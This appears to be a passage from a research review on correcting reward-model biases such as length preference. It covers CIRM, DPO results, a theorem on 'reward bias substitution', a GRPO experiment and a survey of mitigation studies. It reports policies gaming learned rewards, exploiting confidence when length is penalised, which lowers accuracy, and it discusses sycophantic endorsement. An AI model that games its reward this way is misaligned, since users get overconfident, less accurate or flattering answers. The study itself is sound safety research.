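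| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Local regression reversed the correlation in all three Skywork models. On GSM8K it erred in the other direction, raising the four newer models' correlations from between −0.02 and 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.15. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores, which makes the pooled trend negative, so subtracting it rewards length.

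The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to local regression, because Lamparth and colleagues used its standard strength without tuning it for each model. Tuning might reduce the damage, but it would not fix an estimate that mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses. Erasers fitted to responses pooled across prompts and the causal reward model's independence penalty carry the same risk. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average from both the score and the feature before estimating how they are related. Matched pairs of responses to the same prompt remove these averages automatically.

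### Policies trained on CIRM's labels

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* goes beyond selecting responses and uses reward models with neurons fixed by CIRM to label training data. The reward model scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. The researchers then trained two language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

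Each cell below gives the results with the unedited reward model, CIRM and the length penalty, in that order. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 1 to 10.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Characters per response | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 37.5 / 41.9 / 44.5 | 47.5 / 50.1 / 40.2 | 2,193 / 2,201 / 1,571 | 7.45 / 7.53 / 7.29 |
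| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.8 / 39.5 / 44.0 | 49.7 / 51.2 / 46.9 | 2,368 / 2,345 / 1,881 | 7.64 / 7.62 / 7.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 58.8 / 59.2 / 61.5 | 57.2 / 56.6 / 50.0 | 1,779 / 1,739 / 1,400 | 8.01 / 7.89 / 7.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.3 / 57.8 / 61.0 | 58.6 / 60.5 / 54.6 | 1,931 / 1,923 / 1,611 | 8.07 / 8.15 / 8.16 |

CIRM improved the length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 2.2 points on average, and the plain win rate in three. In the fourth, GRM with Gemma, the plain win rate and the MT-Bench score both fell. The researchers describe the improvement as consistent and free of trade-offs, which overstates the result in that setting. Response length changed by about 2% at most, so CIRM's gains can't come from removing much length bias.

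The length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.4 points on average and lowered the plain win rate by 5.3. Which correction looks better therefore depends on whether the judge's preference for longer responses is a bias.

The same experiments show that a reward model with a much higher benchmark score may not produce a policy with a higher win rate. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.6% on RewardBench, about ten points above the unedited FsfairX, but Llama policies trained on the two models' labels had plain win rates of 49.6% and 49.7%.

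### Reward bias substitution

Correcting one bias can also push a policy towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To define it, they compare two policies with the same starting point, one optimised against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward. They check whether the policies differ in the average true quality of their responses, and in the average of any spurious feature other than the one the correction targets.

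| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also made responses less overconfident would be a "contaminated" success, although most developers would welcome the added effect.

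The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can reliably separate successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every test response. The proof constructs four cases in which the test distribution, the reward model and the correction are identical, so every such score is identical too. Only the starting policy differs, and this gives each case a different outcome.

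A small example shows how this works. Let the true reward be accuracy, and let the learned reward be length + confidence + accuracy. The correction removes length, leaving confidence + accuracy. If the features are normally distributed under the starting policy, optimisation raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of every other feature by

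−Cov(feature, length) / β

This covariance depends on how the starting policy writes, which the test set doesn't measure. With β = 1 and every feature scaled to a variance of 1, four starting policies give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
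| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The original proof gives length and confidence a positive correlation, so that confidence falls. The negative sign here fits a policy whose longer answers contain more hedging.)

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

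A second theorem gives a sufficient test, which is to optimise a policy against each version of the reward and then measure the true quality and every spurious feature of the resulting responses. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, but the test is hard to carry out because true quality is hard to measure and nobody has a complete list of spurious features. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two different starting policies, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, repeating the test with weaker corrections shows whether the correction was merely too strong or removed something useful.

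### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO for 600 steps, using the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They penalised length by subtracting λ points from the reward score for every 100 tokens, and used neither concept erasure nor counterfactual training.

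The table gives averages over four random seeds for each value of λ. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the policy's output also included an estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
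| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Share of correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline at λ = 8. The size of the decline is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

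Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution, with the policy exploiting confidence instead of length. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score poorly. Their evidence of harm is stronger than their evidence of substitution. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, and 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy. They did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change, nor did they count refusals. Overcorrection that slightly raised confidence as a side effect would produce much the same results.

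The result also may not carry over to the two remedies, because a fixed penalty is not adjusted to the strength of the bias. This Skywork model's within-prompt length correlation on AlpacaEval was only 0.134, and it already gave padded answers to maths problems lower scores. Subtracting eight points per 100 tokens may well have created a bias towards short answers. Null-space projection and a strict pair penalty would reduce the weight on length to zero without making it negative.

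Length and sycophancy may be linked in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. Removing a reward for length could therefore encourage endorsement. But the models' separate one-word verdicts were not reliably linked to response length, and sycophancy did not change significantly in the training run.

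### What the theorem implies for erasure and counterfactual training

The theorem applies to both remedies. In the example, the corrected reward is confidence + accuracy, which doesn't depend on length. Training on perfect counterfactual pairs would produce this reward, and so would deleting the length direction found from those pairs. Strict counterfactual invariance to length does not prevent substitution, because the policy can still raise its reward through confidence.

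Concept erasure and counterfactual training usually target spurious attributes that someone has named, so the policy can still exploit the others. Correcting several attributes at once helps, but developers can then confirm only that the policy has not switched to another feature they measured.

Retraining also allows substitution inside the reward model, because weight can shift to a related cue, as in the example of pronouns and names. This can't happen in a frozen reward head, because its weights are fixed.

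There is little direct evidence of how policies behave when optimised against a reward corrected by concept erasure. Fein and colleagues tested null-space projection only with best-of-64 selection, which applies far less optimisation pressure than a long reinforcement learning run. They measured length and overall preference, but not whether the selected responses became more confident or more sycophantic.

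### The survey of 30 mitigation studies

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show a successful mitigation by their definition. In five, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality.

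The survey shows that evidence is missing, which doesn't mean the methods fail. The researchers also set its standard themselves, and earlier work could hardly have aimed for it. Daniel Fein and Max Lamparth co-wrote both this paper and the null-space projection study, so the favourable comparison with local regression is not independent. They do, however, count their own method among the five because of the AllenAI model's lower win rate.

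Part of the missing evidence on null-space projection would be easy to collect, because Fein and colleagues already have the responses that each reward model selected before and after the edit. Rating those responses for confidence and sycophancy would show whether removing the length signal had increased either.
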